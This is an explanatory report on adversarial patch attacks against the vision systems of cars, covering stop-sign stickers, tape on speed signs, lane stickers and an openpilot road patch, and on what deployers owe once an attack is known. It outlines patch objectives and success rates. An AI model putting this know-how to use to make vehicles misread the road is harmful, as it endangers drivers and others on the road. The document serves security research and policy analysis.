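# Deployers' responsibility for known adversarial patch attacks on safety-critical vision systems

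## Adversarial patches and the question of who must act

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, computed to make a computer vision model err when the pattern appears in the camera's view. A few well-chosen stickers on a stop sign may make a model label it a speed limit sign, while a human driver still sees a defaced stop sign. Researchers have published such attacks on road signs since 2017. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews later attacks on pedestrian detectors, lane-centring systems and cameras that build a three-dimensional picture of the road.

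The deployer of a vision system is the organisation that puts it into use, such as a carmaker, robotaxi operator, hospital or airport. An attack counts as known once somebody has published it or reported it to the deployer, even if nobody has used it to do harm. Deployers and researchers disagree about what responsibilities a deployer has once an attack is known, and lawyers disagree among themselves. Judging these disagreements requires some understanding of how the attacks work and how widely the early results apply.

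### How an image becomes a label

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image classifier turns those numbers into a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers in which each unit adds up weighted outputs from the layer before. A training procedure adjusts the weights over thousands or millions of labelled pictures until the scores are mostly right, so engineers neither set the weights by hand nor write a rule that a stop sign has eight sides.

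A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, which works for a photograph of a single sign but not for a street scene. Driving systems therefore need object detectors, which both locate and label objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explain how YOLO v2, a fast detector of the time, works. The network divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box it outputs a position and size, a confidence that the box contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software multiplies the confidence by the highest class probability, discards every box whose product falls below a threshold, and then removes boxes that largely overlap. Faster R-CNN, another detector common in the early literature, first proposes regions that may hold an object and then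 labels each region.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, distinguish hiding attacks, which make the system miss an object that is present, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object or sign that is not. A pattern that hides a stop sign from YOLO v2 must push the sign's score below the detection threshold in every box, whereas one that makes a stop sign appear needs to raise the score above the threshold in only one box. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed, and one that detects a nonexistent obstacle may brake in front of traffic.

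### Why a small region can decide the output

Every pixel contributes to the scores, and anyone who knows a network's weights can calculate how much each score would change if a given pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Training uses this quantity, the gradient, to adjust the weights, but an attacker can use it to adjust the picture instead. Early attacks spread changes too faint for people to notice over all the pixels, which requires control of the digital image. A patch changes only one region, but as strongly as the attacker likes, so it can be a physical object.

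The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). They photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a round, brightly coloured sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. They believed, but did not separately test, that this happens because a classifier must give one label to pictures that contain several things, and so learns to respond to the most prominent item. A computed pattern can be far more prominent to the network than any real object. As a control, they also tried a plain picture of a toaster, which worked much less well than the computed patch. The effect therefore depends on the computation, and an ordinary sticker or scrawl of the same size would not normally reproduce it.

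*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) points out that a small symbol at the centre of a road sign, such as the digits of a speed limit, determines the sign's class. A modest-sized sticker can therefore cover much of what distinguishes one sign from another.

### The patch objective

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next, once the camera has moved or the sun has gone in. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the variation into the calculation, a method they named Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker looks for the pattern that causes the most error on average over the conditions in which a camera might meet it: position, scale, angle, light and the inaccuracies of printing. The version for patches comes from Brown and colleagues.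 In slightly different notation, it gives every candidate pattern a score and picks the pattern that scores highest:

$$S(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(w \mid A(x, p, t, l))\big], \qquad p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} S(p)$$

Here *p* is a candidate pattern, *S*(*p*) is its score, *x* is a background picture from a collection, *l* is a location in that picture, and *t* is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. The operation *A* applies the transformation to the pattern and pastes it into the picture at that location. *P*(*w* | …) is the probability that the model then assigns to *w*, the wrong label the attacker wants. The logarithm gives outright failures a heavy weight, so a pattern that works very well in a few scenes and not at all in the rest scores badly. 𝔼 is the average over backgrounds, transformations and locations, and "arg max" means that *p*\* is the pattern with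 the highest average. An attacker who would accept any mistake can instead maximise the model's error on the true label.

Because the average covers many backgrounds, the finished patch is not tied to any one scene. One person can compute it, and others can print it without understanding the mathematics.

Athalye and colleagues tested the averaging idea on solid objects. They computed a surface colouring for a 3D-printed turtle, allowing for distance, rotation, lighting, camera noise and colour errors in the printer, and photographed the result 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in two. A baseball coloured to be classified as "espresso" received that label in 59 photographs. A pattern that must work in a wider range of conditions generally has to depart further from the object's normal appearance,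 and it may also be less effective. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports experiments on driving planners, which are models that turn camera images into a path for the car. The collision rate was 13.6% with one fixed patch, against 38.4% when the attacker could alter the digital pixels directly.

### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made the subject famous with an example in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted to alter a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it as a speed limit sign and passers-by would ignore the alteration. They extended the averaging described above with a mask, which confined the pattern to chosen areas of the sign, and a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They used both simulated changes and photographs of real signs under varied conditions. The result was black and white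 stickers that resembled graffiti, so that the attack would, in their phrase, "hide in the human psyche".

The team built two classifiers. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 kinds of American sign, was 91% accurate on ordinary test pictures. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German collection with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, was 95.7% accurate. In the laboratory test, the team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. LISA-CNN labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 pictures with the most successful stickers, and in two thirds of them with another set that spelled out words. GTSRB-CNN gave the attackers' chosen label, "Speed Limit 80", in 80% of its pictures.

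In the drive-by test, a car with a smartphone fixed to it approached the sign from about 250 feet at no more than 20 mph, and the classifiers labeled every tenth frame of the video. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of frames against LISA-CNN and 87.5% against GTSRB-CNN. In the same test with a clean sign, LISA-CNN classified every frame correctly.

These results come from two research networks whose outputs did not control a car. The researchers knew every weight of both models. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classification, which no one would do for a vehicle in use. When they tried a looser, partly random crop, the share of pictures given the attackers' chosen label fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, although other wrong labels brought the total error to 90% and 100%. In some cases, the wrong label also won only narrowly. At five feet and 45 degrees,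 LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) immediately objected to the cropping in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos from an early version of the sticker work, and both detected the altered signs about as well as genuine ones. They argued that a close crop removes most of the effect of distance and slant, which a physical attack has to survive. The 32-by-32-pixel images also made the attack easier, because fewer pixels had to change. A detector has to find its own box and places it imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

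That held for less than a year. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues extended the calculation to cover changes in the sign's position and size within the scene, and used it to attack the YOLO v2 detector. A full-size adversarial poster over the sign hid it in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors; stickers did so in 85% and 63.5%. Zhao and colleagues then reported attacks that worked from 1 to 25 metres and up to 60 degrees to either side, with success rates above 60% against YOLO v3 and 78% against Faster R-CNN in various outdoor settings. The sceptics' broader point, that the meaning of a success rate depends on the details of the tested system, has held up much better.

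In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) compared eight network designs and found LISA-CNN's the easiest to fool. The training data also mattered. When they moved a camera towards printed stop signs on a wall, their less visible attack succeeded every time against that design trained on American signs, but only 1.71% of the time against the same design trained on German ones. The 2017 figures should therefore not be used to judge how vulnerable road-sign recognition is in general, especially in a product.

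### What an attacker needs to know

Eykholt and colleagues computed their sticker attack with full knowledge of the target model, which makes it a white-box attack. They justified this choice by arguing that a determined attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, and that defences should be tested against the strongest attacker. Someone without that access can try a transfer attack, computing the pattern on an available model and hoping it also works on the target.

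A patch computed for one network sometimes fools another. The poster that Eykholt and colleagues computed for YOLO v2 also hid the stop sign from Faster R-CNN, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. Brown and colleagues tried their toaster patch on a commercial phone app and saw some effect, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. A recent test suggests that newer networks are still vulnerable. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes stickers of the 2017 type on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface. Four undefended networks, including two of the more recent transformer type, identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The test used one sign, photographed from less than five metres away, so the percentage means little, but it does show that the attack still works on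 networks other than LISA-CNN.

A carmaker can learn from such papers that attacks on its own system are plausible, but to find out whether a particular published pattern works on its product, it has to test that pattern.

### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

The tests of stickers and posters above measured model-level success, the share of images or video frames in which the vision model errs. Road safety depends on system-level success, the share of trials in which the whole product behaves wrongly. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, describes a chain of perception, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply data, which software combines with maps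 and past observations before the vehicle steers or brakes. An error in one camera frame may therefore not affect what the vehicle does. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), where pedestrians carried the patches, several patterns produced many false stop-sign detections, but the car still did not stop. The paper leaves the reason for future work.

A human may also be able to prevent harm, depending on how automated the car is. The usual scale for driving automation, SAE J3016, runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere. Up to level 2, driver assistance may steer and brake, but a human driver must supervise at all times. Automated driving starts at level 3, where the car drives itself under stated conditions and a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the car doesn't need that person as long as it stays within its stated conditions.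 A misread sign on a driver-assistance display may be a nuisance that the driver corrects without thinking, but in an empty robotaxi only the vehicle's own systems can catch the same error.

### Who can change what

Several parties could prevent a patch from causing a crash, and each controls a different part of the situation.

| Party | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The scene in front of the camera; needs no access to the vehicle |
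| Model supplier | Training data, network design and tests before delivery |
| Manufacturer | Choice of model and sensors, cross-checks between them, instructions, software updates |
| Operator | Where, when and how fast the system runs; monitoring; withdrawal from service |
| Supervising human | The vehicle's behaviour in the moment, given enough time to notice |
| Road authority | The signs and road surface, through inspection, cleaning and replacement |

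One organisation can have several of these roles. A robotaxi company may train its own models, fit the sensors and run the fleet. With a private car, the owner chooses when to switch the assistance on, while the manufacturer controls the software. Dede and colleagues draw attention to the car industry's long supply chains, which now include pre-trained models from third parties. A carmaker that buys a finished camera unit may be unable to run a white-box test on it without the supplier's help. The road authority can remove a sticker, but its inspectors cannot easily tell an adversarial patch from ordinary vandalism. Legal definitions of "manufacturer" and "deployer" do not always match who does what in practice.

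Once an attack is public, a deployer has five options and can combine most of them. It can test whether the attack works on its own system. It can fix the weakness, for example by retraining the model or checking each detected sign against a map. It can restrict the system to certain roads or speeds until a fix exists. It can warn drivers, customers or the authorities. Or it can accept the risk, which is in effect what a deployer does if it never investigates. Dede and colleagues recommended in 2021 that the industry assess the security of its AI components throughout their life and plan how to handle newly discovered weaknesses. They acknowledged that the evidence at that point came from theory and controlled experiments.

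Whether a deployer must do any of this or may accept the risk depends on how likely someone is to use the attack outside a laboratory and how badly it could hurt people. It also depends on how much a remedy would cost, how much it would reduce accuracy on unaltered signs, and whether someone else listed in the table could prevent the harm more easily.

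## Tape on a speed sign and stickers on a lane

The sticker attacks of 2017 and 2018 fooled research models that did not control a car. From 2019, researchers published tests of similar markings on driver assistance products that people already owned. One team made a Tesla accelerate by putting a strip of tape on a speed limit sign, and another made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane by putting stickers on the road. A university team then designed a road patch that looked like dirt to make a car leave its lane before its driver could react. The US road safety regulator cites two of these demonstrations in its cybersecurity guidance.

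All three teams reported their findings to manufacturers. The companies mainly replied that a human might also have misread the sign and that the driver is there to correct the car.

### From a laboratory webcam to a Tesla

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by the security company's researchers on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). The tape experiment started in a laboratory, where they reproduced published attacks on road-sign classifiers, including the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, using their own classifier and a webcam. The classifier still labelled signs correctly when the researchers covered part of a sign or put stickers on it at random. But stickers with a carefully chosen colour, size and position made it label a stop sign "Added Lane" and a 35 mph sign 45 mph. The attack on the speed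 sign also fooled three standard image networks, which gave the researchers some reason to try it on a model they could not inspect.

The researchers moved from stop signs to speed limits because, as they understood it, cars at the time did not use stop signs to control the brakes, but some did use speed limits read by a camera. They tested a Tesla Model S and a Model X, both built in 2016 with a camera system from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier owned by Intel. The system ran on Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The stickers worked almost immediately, and the Tesla displayed a limit of 85 mph at a 35 mph sign. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working. The camera still read 85 when they had reduced the four stickers to a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

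By that point, the attack used little of the original computation. The four stickers were an adversarial patch in the strict sense, but the researchers found the tape by trial and error, and it changed the shape of the digit. The result is therefore better evidence of how one product handled a damaged sign than of hidden weaknesses in neural networks.

According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit*, the team ran 125 trials on the Model X over four days, with various arrangements of stickers. The camera read 85 in 25 of the 43 trials with the two-inch strip, or 58%.

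McAfee's researchers wanted to know whether the wrong number could affect the car's speed. They learned from owners' forums and Tesla's release notes that the cruise control could adopt the limit the camera had read. The driver had to double-tap the cruise control lever after the camera misread the sign. The researchers tested this on a colleague's Tesla. Whenever the camera had read 85, the cruise control set its target to 85 mph and the car began to accelerate. In the published video, the driver brakes at about 50 mph. System-level success would therefore be roughly the same 58% for a driver who double-tapped at the right moment, and zero for anyone else. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, could not explain why the order of the steps mattered. He put this down to Tesla's proprietary software, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020).

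The danger was limited in other ways too. In *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, Stumpf (2020) points out that this kind of cruise control mainly responds to the vehicle in front, so the tape could not make a Tesla ram stopped traffic. Beene (2020) reports in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that Povolny told Bloomberg an attack outside the laboratory was "quite improbable" until cars were truly autonomous. The McAfee team also tried the tape on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, and it did not fool the camera. The team called that test very limited, and it does not show how newer cars behave in general. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) studied that question by testing sign stickers on several consumer models.

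### Would a human misread the sign?

Mobileye did not consider the tape an adversarial attack because it "can confuse a human eye", its spokesperson told Gizmodo. The spokesperson added that regulators determine the fonts on signs, so developers of driver assistance concentrate on harder problems. The spokesperson also said that this system was designed to support human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would use other technology as well, such as crowdsourced maps, to check the camera's readings.

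Nobody seems to have tested the claim that people would still read the altered sign correctly. McAfee's researchers wrote that many people who saw it did not notice the alteration, but someone who misread the sign as 85 might not have noticed either. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* claims that no sober, sighted human would be fooled. That is probably true of someone looking at a photograph, but a driver glancing at the sign for half a second in the rain might do worse. A simple experiment with drivers could have measured the difference.

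But if Mobileye is right that people sometimes misread the taped sign, a scratch or a smear of dirt in the same place might cause the same misreading without any attacker. Signs often get damaged, and a company that sells a sign reader has to expect that. If the tape is not an attack, the misreading is an ordinary reliability problem, and the company can't blame a wrongdoer for it.

The comparison with a human also leaves out the other information a driver uses. A driver who misreads one digit still sees houses and driveways, remembers the last sign and knows that a limit of 85 mph is very unusual. The Tesla had no effective check of this kind. Once the driver had double-tapped the lever, a single implausible reading set the target speed. This is a fault whether or not the tape counts as adversarial, so disputing that label, as Mobileye's reply does, doesn't address it.

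Mobileye's other argument, that the system was built to support human drivers, is stronger. The error became dangerous only when Tesla let the cruise control use the reading, so the argument helps Mobileye, which supplied the component, more than Tesla, which decided how to use its output. Even so, in its remark about maps, Mobileye effectively admitted that a camera reading alone is not good enough to control an autonomous car's speed.

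*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* describes another test of the company's position, in which a projector carried by a drone fooled a Mobileye device. The device, fitted to a Renault Captur, tells the driver about speed limits but does not steer, brake or accelerate. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that when the researchers projected a false sign onto a building, the displayed limit jumped from 30 to 90 km/h. The device ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted ones of the wrong colour and size. A projection lasting a tenth of a second, too short for many people to see, was enough to fool it.

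No driver would mistake a flash of light on a wall for a road sign, so Mobileye could not argue here that people would make the same error. Its executives still told Ars Technica that there was no vulnerability, because they counted an input as spoofing only if a human would not be expected to recognise it as an attack. Since Mobileye also dismissed the tape because it could fool people, the only alterations left to worry about would be those that people overlook while still reading the sign correctly. The tape was one of these if the impressions of McAfee's researchers are accurate.

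Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Beene about a more useful standard. She wanted autonomous cars to take a "vision test" of whether they detect what they meet on real roads and respond safely. The test would have to include some damaged and altered signs, but nobody would first need to decide whether each alteration was an attack.

### Three stickers and an oncoming lane

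Tencent Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* in 2019, a year before McAfee's work on Tesla. The paper covers three findings about Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The team switched on the automatic wipers in dry conditions by showing the car a computed image. They broke into the car's software and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. They also put stickers on the road that led the car into the oncoming lane.

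The lane attack exploited Autopilot's ability to detect damaged lane markings. The researchers first damaged markings to see whether Autopilot would lose them, but it still detected them well. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* suggests that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly hidden lines. Software that can reconstruct a lane from a few fragments may also detect one in unrelated marks, and three small stickers were enough to make Autopilot do so. This was in effect an appearing attack that created a false lane instead of a false object.

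The stickers worked on a part of the road without lane lines, where no real markings conflicted with them. The team did not compute the stickers' pattern systematically, so, like McAfee's tape, they are a borderline case of an adversarial patch. The test shows how little material it took to redirect a real car, but not how often an attacker would succeed on an ordinary marked road.

The team, quoted in Boing Boing (2019), said that the car's driving decision in their experiment depended only on what the camera identified as a lane. If the car had detected that the false lane led into oncoming traffic, they said, it should have ignored the lane. They had in mind a check on whether the detected lane made sense, much like the missing check on an 85 mph limit.

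Tesla responded publicly that the stickers were "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot" and said drivers should always be prepared to use the steering wheel or brakes. It also dismissed the wiper experiment, in which the researchers had placed a television directly in front of the windscreen, and noted that the automatic wiper setting was still a test version that drivers could switch off. On the gamepad, however, Tesla said it had fixed the main weakness with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before Keen Lab reported the research.

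Tesla therefore treated the break-in as a security fault to repair and the stickers as a situation for the driver to handle. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla nonetheless told the researchers that their work did not qualify for a payment under its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws.

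There is a reasonable case for the distinction. An intruder in a car's software may be able to take control without the driver's knowledge, perhaps in many cars at once, while stickers affect only cars at one place on one road. Autopilot is also a driver-assistance system, so supervision was part of the design from the start. Stumpf likewise holds that drivers are ultimately responsible for their vehicles, though he adds that this is how things work "in a perfect world".

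Taken literally, however, the override argument would excuse almost any driver-assistance error. Tesla evidently did not believe that, since it made lane recognition cope with damaged lines even though a driver can override lane mistakes as well. The argument also leaves out people outside the car, who have not agreed to rely on the driver's attention. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, said in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* that McAfee's findings showed how dangerous the feature could be for everyone on the road.

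Tesla's answer depends mainly on how much time the driver has to react. In the tape case, the driver had just operated the cruise control, could feel the car accelerate and had several seconds to brake. A driver whose car leaves its lane may have much less time.

### Designing a patch to beat the driver

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) included the driver's reaction time in their definition of a successful attack. They targeted openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a special dashcam. Its lane-centring function finds the lane lines in the camera image, plots a path midway between them and steers along it.

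The researchers assumed a white-box attacker, who has the same system as the victim and knows fully how it works. The attacker also knows basic facts about the car, such as its wheelbase, and has driven the target road once to record what the camera sees. The victim drives at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead. At a quiet hour, the attacker poses as a road worker and sticks down a printed sheet like those used to repair cracks. The pattern uses only shades of grey that resemble dirt. The real lane lines remain visible on the sheet, and the false dirt must be darker than the lines.

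Openpilot limited how quickly the steering could turn, so a single misread frame could shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The pattern therefore has to work in frame after frame, while the car's own movement keeps changing the view. The researchers calculated this loop for every candidate pattern. In simplified notation:

$$X_t = \mathrm{View}(P, S_t), \qquad \tau_t = \mathrm{ALC}(X_t, S_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = \mathrm{MM}(S_t, \tau_t)$$

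*P* is the pattern and *S*ₜ is the car's position, heading and speed at frame *t*. *X*ₜ is the camera image from there, which the researchers obtained by shifting and rotating the recorded road images. ALC is the automated lane-centring system, which outputs a steering angle *τ*ₜ. MM is a motion model, a set of equations that predicts where that steering angle will take the car by the next frame.

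The attacker wants the largest possible steering error, but cannot optimize the pattern for it directly because the steering calculation includes steps through which the gradient cannot be computed. The researchers instead adjusted the pattern to bend the planned path as sharply as possible to one side, since a car that follows a bent path will steer off course. They added up the bend over all frames and included a penalty for conspicuous dirt.

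The researchers tested the method on 40 ten-second recordings of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each recording once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 80 attacks. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. An attack succeeded if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, a sideways move of 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the dirt had to be, and the successful ones took about 0.9 seconds on average.

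The researchers used the same recordings, with real lane lines in view, to test plain white lines, a stronger version of Keen Lab's sticker attack. Even in the best position within a 12-metre stretch, a white line succeeded in only 2.5% of scenarios, compared with 66% for a computed patch of that length.

### Is 2.5 seconds a fair test?

The 2.5-second figure comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it. Official British guidance uses three seconds, so Sato and colleagues chose the figure less favourable to their attack. They also cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

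The comparison has weak points. The handbook's figure is for braking, and the researchers applied it to steering, reasoning that a driver whose car steers itself is as passive as one waiting to brake. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel it turn and resist sooner. The car can also reach the lane line without crashing. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds would begin to correct the car about 1.6 seconds after it touched the line, which may be harmless if there is a wide hard shoulder but could be fatal if a truck is approaching in the next lane.

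A driver could also take over before the patch has any effect, because the road ahead looks odd. The researchers showed 100 people images of the approach to a patch on a local road and asked at each point whether they would take control. With the pattern used in most of the experiments, fewer than 15% said they would do so 2.5 seconds before the car reached the line, about the same as for a clean repair patch. The share stayed below 25% even with the most visible dirt and the car about to swerve. An online survey is a poor substitute for driving, but the result is plausible because nobody has taught drivers that a dirty repair can be dangerous.

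The team then used a driving simulator to test what might happen after the car left its lane. They used a 70-metre patch and started the car from 18 positions in each of two scenes, a highway and a local road. In every run, the car hit a concrete barrier on the highway or an oncoming truck on the local road. They also printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed the real openpilot camera at them. The system's steering angle was within about one degree of the intended 23.4 degrees to the left, and it stayed between 20 and 24 degrees left under 12 lighting conditions. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right.

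Finally, they drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. They fed the false lane lines from the simulation directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attack trials and in none of the ten trials without the false data. Openpilot's lane departure warning did not sound, because it relied on the same false lane lines. Toyota's collision warning sounded in five of the ten attack trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues attribute this to Toyota's cautious settings, which avoid needless emergency stops. The cardboard may also have contributed, since it reflects radar poorly.

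So no full-size printed patch steered a moving car in these experiments. The researchers tested each step of the attack separately, and they acknowledge that they did not test the steps together, citing safety and the lack of a private track. They also could not test Tesla's lane centring because its software is closed, so their results do not prove that a Tesla driver would be too slow to correct the steering error caused by Keen Lab's stickers.

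They do undermine the general claim that a driver can always correct the car. A company that relies on the driver needs evidence of how much time its system leaves after an error and how drivers behave in that time. Tesla's published reply included neither. Such evidence would probably have supported the company in the case of McAfee's tape, but it might well not do so for a sudden swerve.

The patch is also much harder to deploy than tape. Sato and colleagues found that eight smaller sheets, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios, and estimated that two people could lay each one in five to ten seconds. Attackers would still have to put more than 100 square metres of printed material on a live road, and do the recording and computation beforehand. Someone who only wants to cause a crash has easier ways to do it, which is a fair reason to give the attack a lower priority but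 not to skip investigating it.

### What the companies changed

Sato and colleagues say on their project page that in August 2020 they notified 13 companies developing lane-centring systems. Ten replied that they had started investigations, and some met the researchers. The other three had not confirmed an investigation, which is the least a deployer can do about a known attack. The researchers do not name the companies there or report any change to a product.

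The researchers had no obvious fix to offer with their warning. They tried five simple ways of filtering the camera image, but the attack stayed at least 99% effective at every setting that did not harm normal driving. They thought comparing the lane lines the camera detects with a detailed map was more promising, but somebody would have to build and maintain such maps, and errors in locating the car could cause false alarms.

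McAfee notified Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published in February 2020. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced a plan to change the cars already on the road. Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such cases, and McAfee's brief test was consistent with this. Tesla's newer cars had different cameras and in 2020 did not appear to read speed signs at all. This was not a response to the tape, because Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016, before McAfee's warning.

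| Demonstration | What the company said or did | Known change to cars already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Tape on a speed sign | Tesla: no fix for that hardware; Mobileye: newer cameras cope | None announced |
| Stickers on the lane | Tesla: the driver can override | None announced |
| Remote control of the steering | Tesla: security updates in 2017 and 2018 | Main weakness fixed |
| Dirty road patch | Ten of 13 companies: investigations started | None reported |

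Povolny told MIT Technology Review that Teslas with the first generation of hardware could not be upgraded to a later one. That explains why Tesla did not replace the camera, but not why it did not change the cruise control. Tesla had announced the link between the sign reading and the set speed in a software release, so another release could presumably have removed it or asked the driver to confirm a large jump. Such a change would have stopped a misreading from accelerating the car, though the camera would still have misread signs and drivers would have lost a minor convenience.

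Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip was also in other manufacturers' cars. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable to this trick and that the chip might be in as many as 5.7 million vehicles worldwide, including Audis, Mazdas and Nissans. The larger number is a rough one that he got by subtracting one published Mobileye total from another. Nobody appeared to have run the test on those other makes, and some of the cars may only have displayed the limit, so the number doesn't show how many cars were dangerous.

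McAfee could not know which other cars connected the camera to their speed control, and it reported notifying only Tesla and Mobileye. A supplier is much better placed to pass on the warning because it knows which carmakers bought the part. Each carmaker knows what it connected to the camera and how to reach its customers. If the supplier decides that the finding is not an attack and tells nobody, the other carmakers and their customers have to learn about it from the news.

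Researchers usually notify a vendor before publishing, at least 90 days ahead in McAfee's case, on the assumption that the vendor will use the time to prepare a fix. When no fix is coming, publication warns owners, who can avoid double-tapping the lever near a sign that looks wrong, but it also shows potential attackers where to put the tape.

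## Sign attacks tested on cars on sale

In McAfee's and Keen Lab's tests on Teslas, the markings that worked best were simple tape and stickers, not patterns computed on a research model. Two other teams tried signs with computed patterns on production cars. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, computed grey smudges that looked like wear on speed limit signs. They reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that the signs consistently fooled a real car as it drove by. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* that one pattern hid a sign from a new 2021 car and another made the car misread a sign. They did not name the car model.

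Results like these prove that an attack can work on some product, but another carmaker cannot tell from them whether its own cars are vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried published attacks on four recent cars, and nearly all the attacks failed.

### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

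Wang and colleagues chose hiding attacks that had already fooled models other than the one they were computed for. Three qualified: the 2018 stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and the attacks of Zhao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original target models, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as reported, and Zhao's did better (84.5%, compared with the reported 60.5%). Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain their later failures.

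The cars' software was closed, so these were transfer attacks. The team computed each pattern on two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. This gave five pairings of car and sign, or 30 combinations with the three attacks and two detectors.

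The researchers put the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, three times for each combination. They measured system-level success by the car's display. A hiding attack succeeded if the display did not show the stop sign before the car passed it, or the speed limit as the car went by. Without stickers, every car displayed every sign.

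| Attack | Average transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

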